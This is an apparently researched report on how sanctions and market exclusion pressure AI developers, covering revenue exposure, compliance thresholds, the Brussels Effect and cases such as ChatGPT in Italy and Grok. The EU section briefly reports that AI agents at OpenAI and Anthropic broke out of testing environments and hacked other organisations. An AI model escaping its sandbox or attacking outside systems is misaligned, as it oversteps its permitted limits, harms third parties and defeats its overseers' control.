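# Market Exclusion and Market Size in a Sanctions Cascade Against an AI Company

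## What a sanctions cascade is and where an AI firm is exposed

In a sanctions cascade, one government's measure against a company makes further measures, or withdrawals by private businesses, more likely, so the company loses more than it would from the first measure alone. This report covers companies that develop AI models or sell AI services. Economists developed most of the formal theory of sanctions for cases where the target is a country, so applying it to a single company extends it beyond its original use.

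In a hypothetical cascade, Norvane, a developer headquartered in country A, sells access to a language model around the world. Country B finds that the model helped users break into hospital networks and bans businesses on its territory from buying from Norvane. A cloud company that supplies a third of Norvane's computing power has large government contracts in B and declines to renew Norvane's lease. Countries C and D, whose regulators had been undecided, cite B's finding and copy the ban within two months. Norvane's bank, which had lent against sales that Norvane has now lost, closes the credit line. Country A does nothing, and country E keeps buying.

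B's order is a sanction, a government measure that forbids or penalises dealings with a named firm in order to change its conduct or limit what it can do. Norvane, the targeted firm, suffers market exclusion in B, C and D. Market exclusion is the loss of the ability to sell in a jurisdiction, either by law or because buyers withdraw. The lost lease and credit are input denial, the loss of supplies the firm needs, such as chips, cloud computing, finance or software. B, C and D are a coalition, meaning only that they apply measures against the same firm at the same time, with or without a treaty. A is the home state, which has direct legal authority over the firm's headquarters, staff and assets. E is a holdout, a jurisdiction that keeps trading with the firm. The cloud company left although no law required it to, which lawyers call over-compliance. If B had threatened to punish foreign hosts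 for serving Norvane, that threat would have been a secondary sanction.

The three banning countries might account for 8 percent of world GDP, 25 percent of Norvane's revenue and none of the world's supply of advanced chips. Coalition weight is the share of a total that the coalition controls, so anyone giving a figure for it has to state the total.

The phrase "sanctions cascade" has no settled definition in writing on AI. Financier Worldwide's *Sanctions in the age of AI* (2025), for example, does not use it when describing the spread of sanctions to AI software and the difficulty of enforcing them there. Here it means that one government's action causes others to act, which distinguishes a cascade from several governments acting independently on the same news. If C and D had read the hospital reports and reached B's conclusion on their own, the dates and Norvane's lost sales would be the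 same, but B's order would not have caused the later ones, and persuading B to relent would not reopen C's and D's markets. The test is whether C would have acted if B had not. Dates alone cannot settle that, but it helps if C's order cites B's finding, C's law refers to B's list, or a departing supplier gives the ban as its reason.

A boycott is a refusal by buyers to deal with a firm, and it needs no government measure behind it. Buyers are part of the cascade only if they leave because of a sanction, not because they dislike the firm. Retaliation is also distinct from a cascade. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* describes an example from June 2026. Two weeks after the US Defense Department named Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies as "Chinese military companies", China barred its public bodies from buying the products of 46 US firms and cut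 ten US entities off from Chinese dual-use goods. These sanctions applied to other firms and did not widen Alibaba's own exclusion.

### The instruments

Governments can act against a firm in several ways, and the difference between them lies mostly in who has to obey.

| Instrument | Who must obey | What it closes to the targeted firm |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Everyone under the sanctioning state's jurisdiction, including banks | Its property there, and nearly all sales, purchases, loans and payments involving people and companies there |
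| Entity List (US Commerce Department) | Anyone exporting items under US control | Supplies of those items, unless the department grants a licence; the firm may still sell |
| Procurement ban | Public bodies, and in some cases their contractors | Sales to government, and in some cases sales to government suppliers |
| Section 1260H list (US Defense Department) | Nobody, by the listing alone | Nothing by itself; a separate law closes Defense Department contracts |
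| Order to withdraw a product | The targeted firm | The named product, for the customers the order covers |
| Network or app-store block | Internet providers or app stores in the jurisdiction | The firm's website or app there; copies of its model on other companies' servers may stay within reach |

Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes an asset freeze as arguably the strongest sanction a country can impose, especially one as central to world finance as the United States. Once the US Treasury designates a firm, US persons must freeze any of its property that comes within US jurisdiction and generally may not deal with the firm without permission. The same restrictions generally cover any company in which designated parties together own half or more, even if the Treasury has never named it, so a developer could not avoid them by selling through such a subsidiary.

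The Entity List restricts a company's supplies. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models also known as Z.ai, in January 2025 after US officials alleged that it was working with China's military. According to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*, the listing limited Zhipu's access to certain US technologies and suppliers. It did not close Zhipu's markets. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that revenue rose 132 percent to 724 million yuan in 2025, and the company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The growth is weak evidence that the listing did no harm, since Zhipu might have sold more with better access to chips. Caixin Global also reports that Zhipu raised its prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was short.

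The Section 1260H list is the easiest to misread, because a listing by itself does not freeze assets, stop exports or bar investors. A US defence act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Defense Department to publish a list every year until the end of 2030 of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, counts 188 companies in the June 2026 version. The stated grounds can be thin. For Alibaba and Baidu, both AI developers, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites an indirect affiliation with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies and an affiliation with its industry ministry. DLA Piper (2026) points out that Section 1260H requires only publication, whereas an older provision,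 Section 1237, let the president use emergency economic powers against the companies it covered.

The list's practical force comes from another statute, Section 805 of the 2024 defence act, which since 30 June 2026 has generally barred the Defense Department from contracting with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects the immediate effect to be limited, given which firms are on the list. From 30 June 2027, according to Geopolitechs, the ban will also cover products and services that the department buys indirectly, through contractors and their suppliers. Holland & Knight (2026) also warn that a listed company becomes more likely to be added to the Treasury list that restricts US investors. Under the definition above, the contract ban is a sanction but publishing the list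 is not. A listing can still be the first step of a cascade, because suppliers and investors can infer from it where tougher measures may fall next.

An order to withdraw a product is unusual because it binds the targeted firm directly. Baker McKenzie's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told a leading AI developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, after a report that users could get round the safety guardrails. The developer was Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company switched both models off for every customer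 to be sure of complying. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for one of the models, Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). A single order from Anthropic's home government had removed both models from every market at once. A foreign government can close only its own market, so foreign measures depend much more on other governments joining in.

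### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Anthropic's finances are unusually public because it filed a prospectus for a share listing in October 2026 and added third-quarter figures in early November. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a digest of those filings, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About 79 percent came from usage charges and the other 21 percent from subscriptions. Most usage-based customers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a fragment of text.

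An app-store block would mainly reduce a firm's subscription revenue, while a ban on business dealings would mainly reduce its API revenue. Firms rely on these two sources to different degrees. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* contrasts Zhipu, which sells models as a service to other businesses, with its Chinese rival MiniMax, known for consumer chatbots and video tools. An app-store block would therefore hurt MiniMax far more than Zhipu.

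Few of these sales are guaranteed by contract. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, according to Sacra, less than the $17 billion it took in over the previous three months. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue. If a handful of large customers stopped buying out of caution, the firm could lose as much revenue as it would from a ban in a sizeable country, and lose it faster.

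Part of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, which offer Claude to their own customers on platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a selling cost. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $25, and the computing needed to answer the requests costs $35 (the last two figures are invented). If the platform drops the model, Anthropic's revenue falls by $100, but the firm is only $40 worse off. That $40 is the contribution margin, the revenue left after costs that vary with sales, which goes toward research, training and other fixed costs. The drop in revenue therefore overstates the firm's loss, and does so more for resold access than for direct sales.

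Anthropic also buys computing from the cloud companies. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among its suppliers. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, a reseller of its models, a competitor through Gemini and the counterparty to hosting commitments of at least $121 billion. Amazon committed a further $25 billion of equity in April 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If one such partner left, the firm could lose sales, data centres and capital together, so counting suppliers, resellers and investors separately makes it look more diversified than it is.

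Anthropic held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which gives it time to respond to sanctions. Most of that is the company's own money, but a sanctioning state could freeze whatever lay within its jurisdiction. Staff are exposed mainly to the home state, whose June order applied to employees based on their nationality.

### Why so much of the cost is fixed

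Researching and training a model costs the same however many customers later use it, so a firm that loses half its customers still bears the full cost. In a young firm, research costs can far exceed revenue. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2025 as $27.3 million, and SiliconANGLE (2025) gives its research and development costs for the same six months as $227.5 million, more than eight times as much.

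A research budget is "fixed" only in the sense that it does not fall automatically when sales do. Managers can cut it, but doing so is dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models six months old or less. If that pattern holds, a firm that stopped training new models to save money would soon have little that customers wanted.

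The cost of answering customers' requests varies with sales. One AI company's listing document, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX), shows that its cost of revenue rose from 4.5 million yuan in 2024 to 68.6 million in 2025, mainly because of the computing behind its fast-growing public cloud service. The company made a gross loss in 2025, meaning that its sales brought in less than they cost to supply. Losing customers through market exclusion might even save such a firm cash in the short run, but it would lose the growth that investors were paying for.

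Long contracts turn variable costs into fixed ones. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion of it due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would fall slightly short of that $70 billion. Once the firm has signed for a data centre, it owes the money whether or not anyone uses the machines. Customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Capacity on short contracts is easier to give up but costs significantly more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it was the main reason the company slipped to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic plans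 to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, which is sensible while sales grow but leaves the firm less able to cut costs if several markets close.

### Hosted services and published weights

A sanction's reach also depends on where the model's weights are stored. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and every request goes through those servers. The developer can therefore refuse the customer, the cloud host can stop the machines, or a network operator can block the connection. Because its customers had no copies of the weights, Anthropic could comply with the June order by disabling two models for everyone.

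Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. According to the brokerage KGI (2026), buyers who run a model locally need their own servers and specialist engineers but pay no token fees, while buyers who use a hosted model need no hardware and pay by use or subscription. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Fireworks, a US company that runs models for others, offers it from servers in the United States, according to Sacra. A US ban on dealings with Moonshot could stop payments to the company, and a broader rule could forbid US hosts to offer the model. Neither measure would erase the files that users already hold, though input denial could still keep Moonshot from training a successor.

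Users who run a model's published weights on private servers pay the developer no token fees, so closing their country to the developer takes away little revenue. This matters for how long a firm can hold out. Border checks are no substitute for that financial pressure. Financier Worldwide observes that AI software delivered through the cloud, an API or a download may carry no customs code, which leaves officials without a shipment to inspect. They can still target the servers and payments behind a hosted model, but to restrict a downloaded model they would have to find the copies.

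## How the size of a closed market puts pressure on a firm

A government that closes its market to a developer usually attaches a demand, such as removing a feature, deleting data or submitting to an audit. The developer can meet the demand and keep selling there, or refuse and lose the sales. The pressure to comply depends on how much those sales were worth and how much complying would cost.

### The choice between complying and leaving

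Suppose a firm has annual revenue R, a share s of it comes from the markets that would close, and the contribution margin is a fraction m of revenue. Refusing therefore costs the firm m × s × R a year. If complying costs C a year, a firm that wants the highest profit complies when

m × s × R > C, which is the same as s > C / (m × R).

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, a margin of 60 percent, fixed costs of 45 and a compliance cost of 8. Before any government acts, its contribution margin of 60 covers the fixed costs and leaves a profit of 15. Complying lowers that profit to 7. Refusing lowers profit by 0.6 for each percentage point of revenue lost, so the two choices are equally profitable when the closed market makes up 8/60, or 13.3 percent, of revenue, and above that share the firm complies.

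| Share of revenue closed | Contribution margin left | Profit if the firm refuses | Profit if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 12 | 7 |
| 10% | 54 | 9 | 7 |
| 13.3% | 52 | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 45 | 0 | 7 |
| 40% | 36 | −9 | 7 |

Profit falls much faster than revenue because of fixed costs. Losing 10 percent of revenue cuts profit by 40 percent, from 15 to 9, and losing 25 percent eliminates it. However, fixed costs do not affect the revenue loss at which the firm complies. With fixed costs of 20 instead of 45, the firm would still comply at a loss of 13.3 percent, although it could lose two-thirds of its revenue before it stopped making a profit.

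The more a demand would cost the firm, the larger the closed market must be to persuade it. If compliance cost 30, the closed share would have to exceed half of revenue. If it cost 60 or more, the firm would have no financial reason to agree even if every country joined. A demand to stop training new models could cost that much, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Closing markets could still limit what such a firm can build by shrinking its budget.

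C also includes any loss in other countries if the firm must change its product worldwide. Suppose the change costs 8 and also drives away 5 percent of sales in the markets that stay open. The firm then complies only if 60s is greater than 8 + 3(1 − s), which raises the threshold from 13.3 to about 17.5 percent. For some demands, lost sales are the only cost. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Suppose a government told the company to drop all these customers worldwide. If they were as profitable as other customers and spread evenly across countries, the margin would cancel out of the comparison, and the company would comply to keep any market worth more than 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

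The margin m should subtract only the costs that the firm stops paying when sales stop, and long computing contracts keep many costs running. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic expected in September to spend at least $518 billion with six infrastructure partners, and about 80 percent of that either cannot be cancelled or must be paid however much computing Anthropic uses. A firm in this position saves little on computing when a market closes. In the worked example, the loss on each 100 of revenue might be 90 instead of 60, and the firm would then comply at 8.9 percent.

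A shortage of computing has the opposite effect. A firm with more demand than capacity, as Zhipu had, could sell the computing freed by a closed market to customers elsewhere. It might lose almost no revenue from the closure of a small country's market until it had spare capacity again.

Expectations about the future can also move the threshold. If complying is a one-time expense of 8 and the firm expects the closure to last two years, a market with 6.7 percent of revenue is enough to justify it, ignoring interest. The firm may also fear that other governments will follow. Suppose the first country supplies 8 percent of revenue, worth 4.8 in contribution margin, which is too little to justify spending 8. If refusing brings an even chance that countries with another 12 percent will join, the expected loss rises by 3.6 to 8.4, and the firm complies. This fear is a reason to comply only if satisfying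 the first government would keep the others from acting. The firm may then comply with a government whose market is small in order to prevent a cascade, and because the cascade never happens, that market looks more powerful than it was.

### When investors pay for the losses

Many AI developers lose money for years, which seems to undermine a calculation based on profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina, and it ended that year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. Six months later it held $131.7 billion and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A foreign ban that only caused or deepened a loss would not have forced such a company to do anything.

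Customers in the United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to East Money's *Anthropic's Revenue Structure Exposed* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. If every other country had closed its market that year, the company would have lost a little over a third of its sales. At the worked example's margin of 60 percent, that would have added around $0.9 billion, or about a ninth, to the $8 billion operating loss. Investors were already covering that loss and might well have covered the increase as well.

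Even so, outside money affects how long a firm can refuse more than whether refusing makes sense. If the fixed costs in the example rise to 100, the firm loses 40 a year before any government acts. With a quarter of its revenue at stake, it would lose 55 by refusing and 48 by complying, so investors who hope to get their money back would prefer that it comply.

When a closed market is growing, the sales it would have produced later can count for more than this year's sales. Suppose a market supplies 10 percent of a firm's revenue and brings in a contribution of 6 this year, while compliance costs 8. The firm should refuse if it considers only this year. But if sales there would double next year and the cost of compliance stayed the same, two years of access would bring in 18 and cost 16, so the firm should comply.

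Fast growth also makes the damage hard to see in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue rose about 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, a firm that lost 13.3 percent of its revenue would return to its old total in roughly five weeks, although it would still be smaller than it would have been without the loss. Profits also change for reasons unrelated to governments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's second-quarter operating profit at $974 million. The move from that profit to a $567 million loss was a fall of about $1.5 billion in three months, mainly because of short-term computing and a donation programme. By comparison, losing a tenth of third-quarter sales at a 60 percent margin would have cost about $1 billion.

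A parent company can fund losses, as investors can. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so no plausible loss of Gemini sales in one region would threaten its survival. But a government can also threaten to close its market to Google's advertising business.

Managers may also have goals other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. After the share listing, the co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders would find it hard to make the company accept a demand just because accepting was profitable. The company could also give up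 a market on principle, or accept an expensive safety demand even if refusing would be more profitable.

### Why firms sometimes comply everywhere

A firm that changes its product for one large market may sell the changed version everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect in 2012 because her main examples were European Union rules on matters such as privacy and chemicals. The EU has around 450 million consumers, and many companies have found it cheaper to follow its rules worldwide than to run separate systems, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Brussels power, not Brussels overreach*.

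Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large enough that firms want to stay in it, and its regulators must have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules. Those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere, since otherwise a firm that complied with another country's rules would already comply with these. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move. A bank can shift its funds abroad to escape a regulation, but a company that wants to sell to people in Europe must follow the rules that protect them. Finally, the firm must find it impossible or too expensive to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

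The last condition can also work against the regulator. If a firm cannot split its product, it has to change it for everybody in order to comply. This adds the loss in other countries to C and makes leaving more attractive. If the product splits easily, complying locally costs less, but the rest of the world keeps the old version.

Some parts of an AI service are easier than others to change for a single country. A developer can add an age check, a privacy notice or a filter on the model's answers for users there. Removing a category of training data is harder because the data has already influenced the weights, and a separate version could require a second training run. Separating users by nationality can also be difficult, which is why Anthropic responded to the June order on foreign nationals by switching off both models for everyone.

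Bradford developed her theory for general rules that bind every seller. Applying it to a ban on one named firm extends the theory, and such a ban probably puts more pressure on the firm than a general rule would. Under a general rule, competitors face the same costs, and if they all raise prices, customers bear part of those costs. A firm that is banned alone loses its customers to rivals who can still serve them, and some of those customers may never return.

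Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. They judged it likely that parts of the EU's planned AI rules would change products sold outside Europe, which lawyers call a de facto effect. They also expected other governments to adopt similar rules, a de jure effect, and thought Europe would have more influence than the United States or China. In a sanctions cascade, a de facto effect is one firm's response to losing a market, while a de jure effect brings in more governments.

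In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) pay more attention to how companies resist. They expect firms to act strategically while governments compete over AI, and they describe a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, in which those differences split the market. They think that countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules in clubs, but that high stakes and conflicting interests will also push countries towards isolation.

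Their argument suggests that a firm can adapt its product, evade the rule or leave the market. It might evade the rule by selling through a foreign reseller, or by publishing the weights and letting someone else host them. If evasion preserves half the sales in a closed market, refusing to comply costs the firm half as much, and the threshold in the worked example doubles to 26.7 percent. A ban that covers resellers and payments therefore puts more pressure on a firm than one that only blocks its website, even in the same country.

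### Whether the Brussels Effect is fading

Critics say that Europe no longer has this kind of influence over technology companies. The Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank, finds growing evidence that companies will withhold new services from Europe or offer a reduced version there. CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* adds that the United States might be readier to retaliate against European rules after Donald Trump's re-election, but argues that the EU can still exert influence. A company that withholds a product has judged that its European sales are worth less than the cost of complying. That judgment may hold only temporarily, since a company can launch elsewhere first and enter Europe once it has done the legal work.

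Other critics point to how governments have responded. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that few have imitated the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In it, Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin argues that other regulators find the law hard to copy because it combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single text. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* also expects the EU's influence on AI rules to be limited. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes an alternative in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators around the world learn from one another.

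The EU has also softened its position. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying parts of its AI rules in November 2025 after large technology companies objected. The US Commerce Secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. The article attributes the delay only partly to outside pressure, since some member states and parts of the Commission also wanted it. A firm that expects a government to back down has less reason to comply, because the market may close only briefly or not at all.

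These criticisms are stronger against the de jure effect than against the claim that a closed market puts pressure on a firm. Other parliaments can ignore the AI Act while every large developer continues to obey it in Europe. A market ban doesn't even require a de facto Brussels Effect, because the firm only has to want its European sales, whatever it does with its product elsewhere. Compliance can also be shallow. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that the test of the Act is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes, and that companies mentioning it in their policies proves little. If a government accepts a new policy document as compliance, C is low, and even a small market may be enough to obtain one.

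### Three ways to measure a market

A coalition's share of world GDP is the easiest measure of its weight to find, but it is often a poor guide to lost sales. The EU and China each produce roughly a sixth of world GDP. Anthropic sells in the EU but does not offer its models in China, so a Chinese ban would not reduce its authorised sales. GDP is more useful as a rough sign of what a country might buy in the future, which matters to investors.

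A country's share of world AI spending is a better measure, but the totals usually include chips, servers and data centres, which a developer buys rather than sells. A country building many data centres could account for a large share of AI spending even if its businesses bought few tokens. Its ability to cut off supplies may matter more than its market. A better total for market exclusion is spending on models and AI services, minus what buyers already spend with suppliers that the exclusion would not affect.

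The formula should use the firm's own revenue, broken down by region. In 2025, a little over a third of Anthropic's revenue came from outside the United States. A foreign coalition would have needed to cut off about two-fifths of those sales to reach the worked example's threshold of 13.3 percent. The US government, which is also Anthropic's home government, could cut off nearly two-thirds of the company's revenue by itself.

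Chinese developers differ widely on this measure. According to their Hong Kong listing prospectuses, MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, while Zhipu earned most of its revenue at home. A coalition of foreign governments could therefore cut off most of MiniMax's sales but only a small part of Zhipu's, even though the coalition's share of world GDP would be the same in both cases.

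Regional revenue is an imperfect measure of the loss too. A multinational may buy access through its American headquarters for staff in Germany, so a German ban could end sales that the developer counts as American. Resale is also common, and it makes revenue overstate the loss because the developer pays part of that revenue in fees. East Money reports that Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 revenue, or $2.16 billion, through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, and paid about $351 million in fees for those sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

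Losing a few large customers can hurt a firm more than losing a whole country. Two buyers each supplied about 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so a measure that reached only one of them would have come close to the 13.3 percent threshold. Sacra finds that no customer supplied more than 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue over those nine months was more than seven times the total for 2025, so regional shares from the 2025 accounts may be out of date.

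### ChatGPT, Grok and Clearview

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and promised refunds to subscribers. It restored service on 28 April after publishing more information about how it used data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check in Italy.

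Italy produces about 2 percent of world GDP. If it also supplied 2 percent of a firm's revenue, at a 60 percent margin, the firm could justify spending at most 1.2 percent of its total revenue to keep the market. OpenAI's changes probably cost less than that, because they were additions to its website and sign-up process and did not require retraining its model. If so, its concession to a small market is consistent with the calculation.

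OpenAI also had to consider the rest of Europe. The Italian authority was applying the General Data Protection Regulation, which binds every EU country, and in April 2023 European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI feared losing all of Europe, it might have accepted a higher cost than Italian sales alone could justify. Both explanations fit the outcome, so we cannot tell from this case how much pressure came from Italy and how much from the risk that other countries would follow.

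Several governments acted almost at once against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users generated sexualised images of real people, including children, and posted them on X, the social network that xAI owned. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such images where they were illegal. The Philippines still moved to block Grok in the next two days. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

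Indonesia and Malaysia, which had blocked Grok before the announcement, together produce less than 2 percent of world GDP, and xAI had wealthy backers to cover its heavy losses. Lost profit in Southeast Asia is therefore a weak explanation for the change. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened another two days later, and the European Commission had already ordered X to keep documents about Grok. These authorities could threaten access to much larger markets, and all of them had acted before the change. The blocks may have added urgency, but we can't tell from the timing how much they contributed compared with the other pressure.

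The form of X's response fits Bradford's last condition better. X could limit one kind of image without retraining Grok, and it applied one restriction to all users and another only where local law required it. A firm can split its response this way when the demand concerns a feature of the service. X would have had less room to do so if the governments had objected to what the underlying model had learned.

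Clearview AI shows what happens when a government penalizes a firm that has no local sales to block. The US company collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces, mainly in the United States. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview answered that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. In 2023 the French authority added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the original order.

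The European authorities wanted Clearview to stop collecting the faces of people in their countries and to delete those it held. Complying would have cost money, since photographs seldom show where their subjects live, and a smaller database would have been less useful to American police. Clearview had no European revenue to lose by refusing. When s is zero, the formula predicts that a firm will refuse any demand that costs it something. A fine changes this prediction only if the authority can collect it, and Clearview kept no obvious assets in Europe. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which would have put pressure on people who might want to travel to Europe even though their company did not sell there.

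Clearview's large home market stayed open, and its product's value did not depend on European customers. Most developers of general-purpose models are more exposed because they sell the same service in many countries. Still, the case suggests that GDP can be a poor measure of a coalition's power over a firm, since the authorities that fined Clearview were in one of the world's largest economies.

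### The European Union's power to close its market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

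The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so two companies with the same worldwide revenue face the same maximum, even if one earns half its revenue in the EU and the other earns 5 percent there. For the firm in the worked example, the maximum would be 3, less than the compliance cost of 8, so one fine with no further threat would not make a profit-seeking firm comply. A restriction on sales, by contrast, would cost the firm 0.6 a year for every percentage point of its revenue that came from the EU.

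The date of a decision matters for a company growing as fast as Anthropic because the Act bases the maximum fine on revenue from the financial year before the decision. A fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. A fine in 2027 could reach about $1 billion based on the first nine months of 2026 alone, and fourth-quarter revenue would raise that maximum.

Anthropic and OpenAI may become early test cases for these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents at both companies broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which asked, among other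 things, whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

Neither company has lost any part of the European market over these incidents. A request for information is not a sanction as defined here, nor would a formal investigation be, though customers and other regulators might react to an investigation. The legal basis is also uncertain, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. A company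 that thinks it has an even chance of winning in court would halve the loss it expects from a restriction, so the EU would have to account for twice as much of the company's revenue to make compliance worthwhile.

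## How cutting off supplies differs from closing markets

A firm that loses a market can still sell the same product everywhere else, but losing a supply may leave it with a worse product, or less of it, in every market at once. If the firm's contribution margin is constant, each additional tenth of revenue lost to market closures reduces its profit by the same amount. Losing suppliers, by contrast, does little harm at first, because the firm can buy from the others, but a great deal once few others remain.

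The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger give a formal account of the second pattern in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026).

### Power over a buyer

Clayton and colleagues use "hegemon" for a country, such as the United States or China, that can threaten to withhold inputs from buyers abroad. They define its power over a buyer as the gap between the buyer's profit with the inputs the hegemon controls and its profit without them, after it has rearranged its purchases as well as it can. They measure this gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two profits, which is close to the percentage loss when the gap is small. A buyer that earns 100 with the inputs and 90 without them loses 10% of its profit, a gap of about 10.5 log points.

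The gap also limits what the hegemon can demand, just as the value of lost sales limits what a government can demand by threatening to close its market. The hegemon can widen the gap by making its inputs more useful or the alternatives worse, and the buyer's government can narrow it by improving the alternatives.

The economists show that, under their assumptions, spending shares, elasticities of substitution and one number for returns to scale are enough to estimate this gap for a whole country, without detailed knowledge of every industry. They call their formula a sufficient statistic.

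The calculation starts with a country's spending on foreign suppliers in one sector and the share of that spending the hegemon controls. Withholding that share leaves a poorer set of foreign supplies, so each useful unit costs more. The country then moves some of its spending to domestic suppliers, which limits the increase if they are large and can replace imports well. The formula weights the result by the sector's share of all input spending and adds the weighted results for two sectors, finance and everything else. Finally, it converts higher costs into lost profit. The economists assume returns to scale that leave profits at a fifth of revenue, so a 1 percent rise in input costs reduces profits by about 4 percent.

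### Why the last suppliers matter most

The step that matters most here is the rise in the cost of the foreign supplies. Suppose a coalition withholds suppliers that used to receive a share w of the buyer's spending on a basket of inputs. The cost of one unit of the basket is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (σ − 1)),

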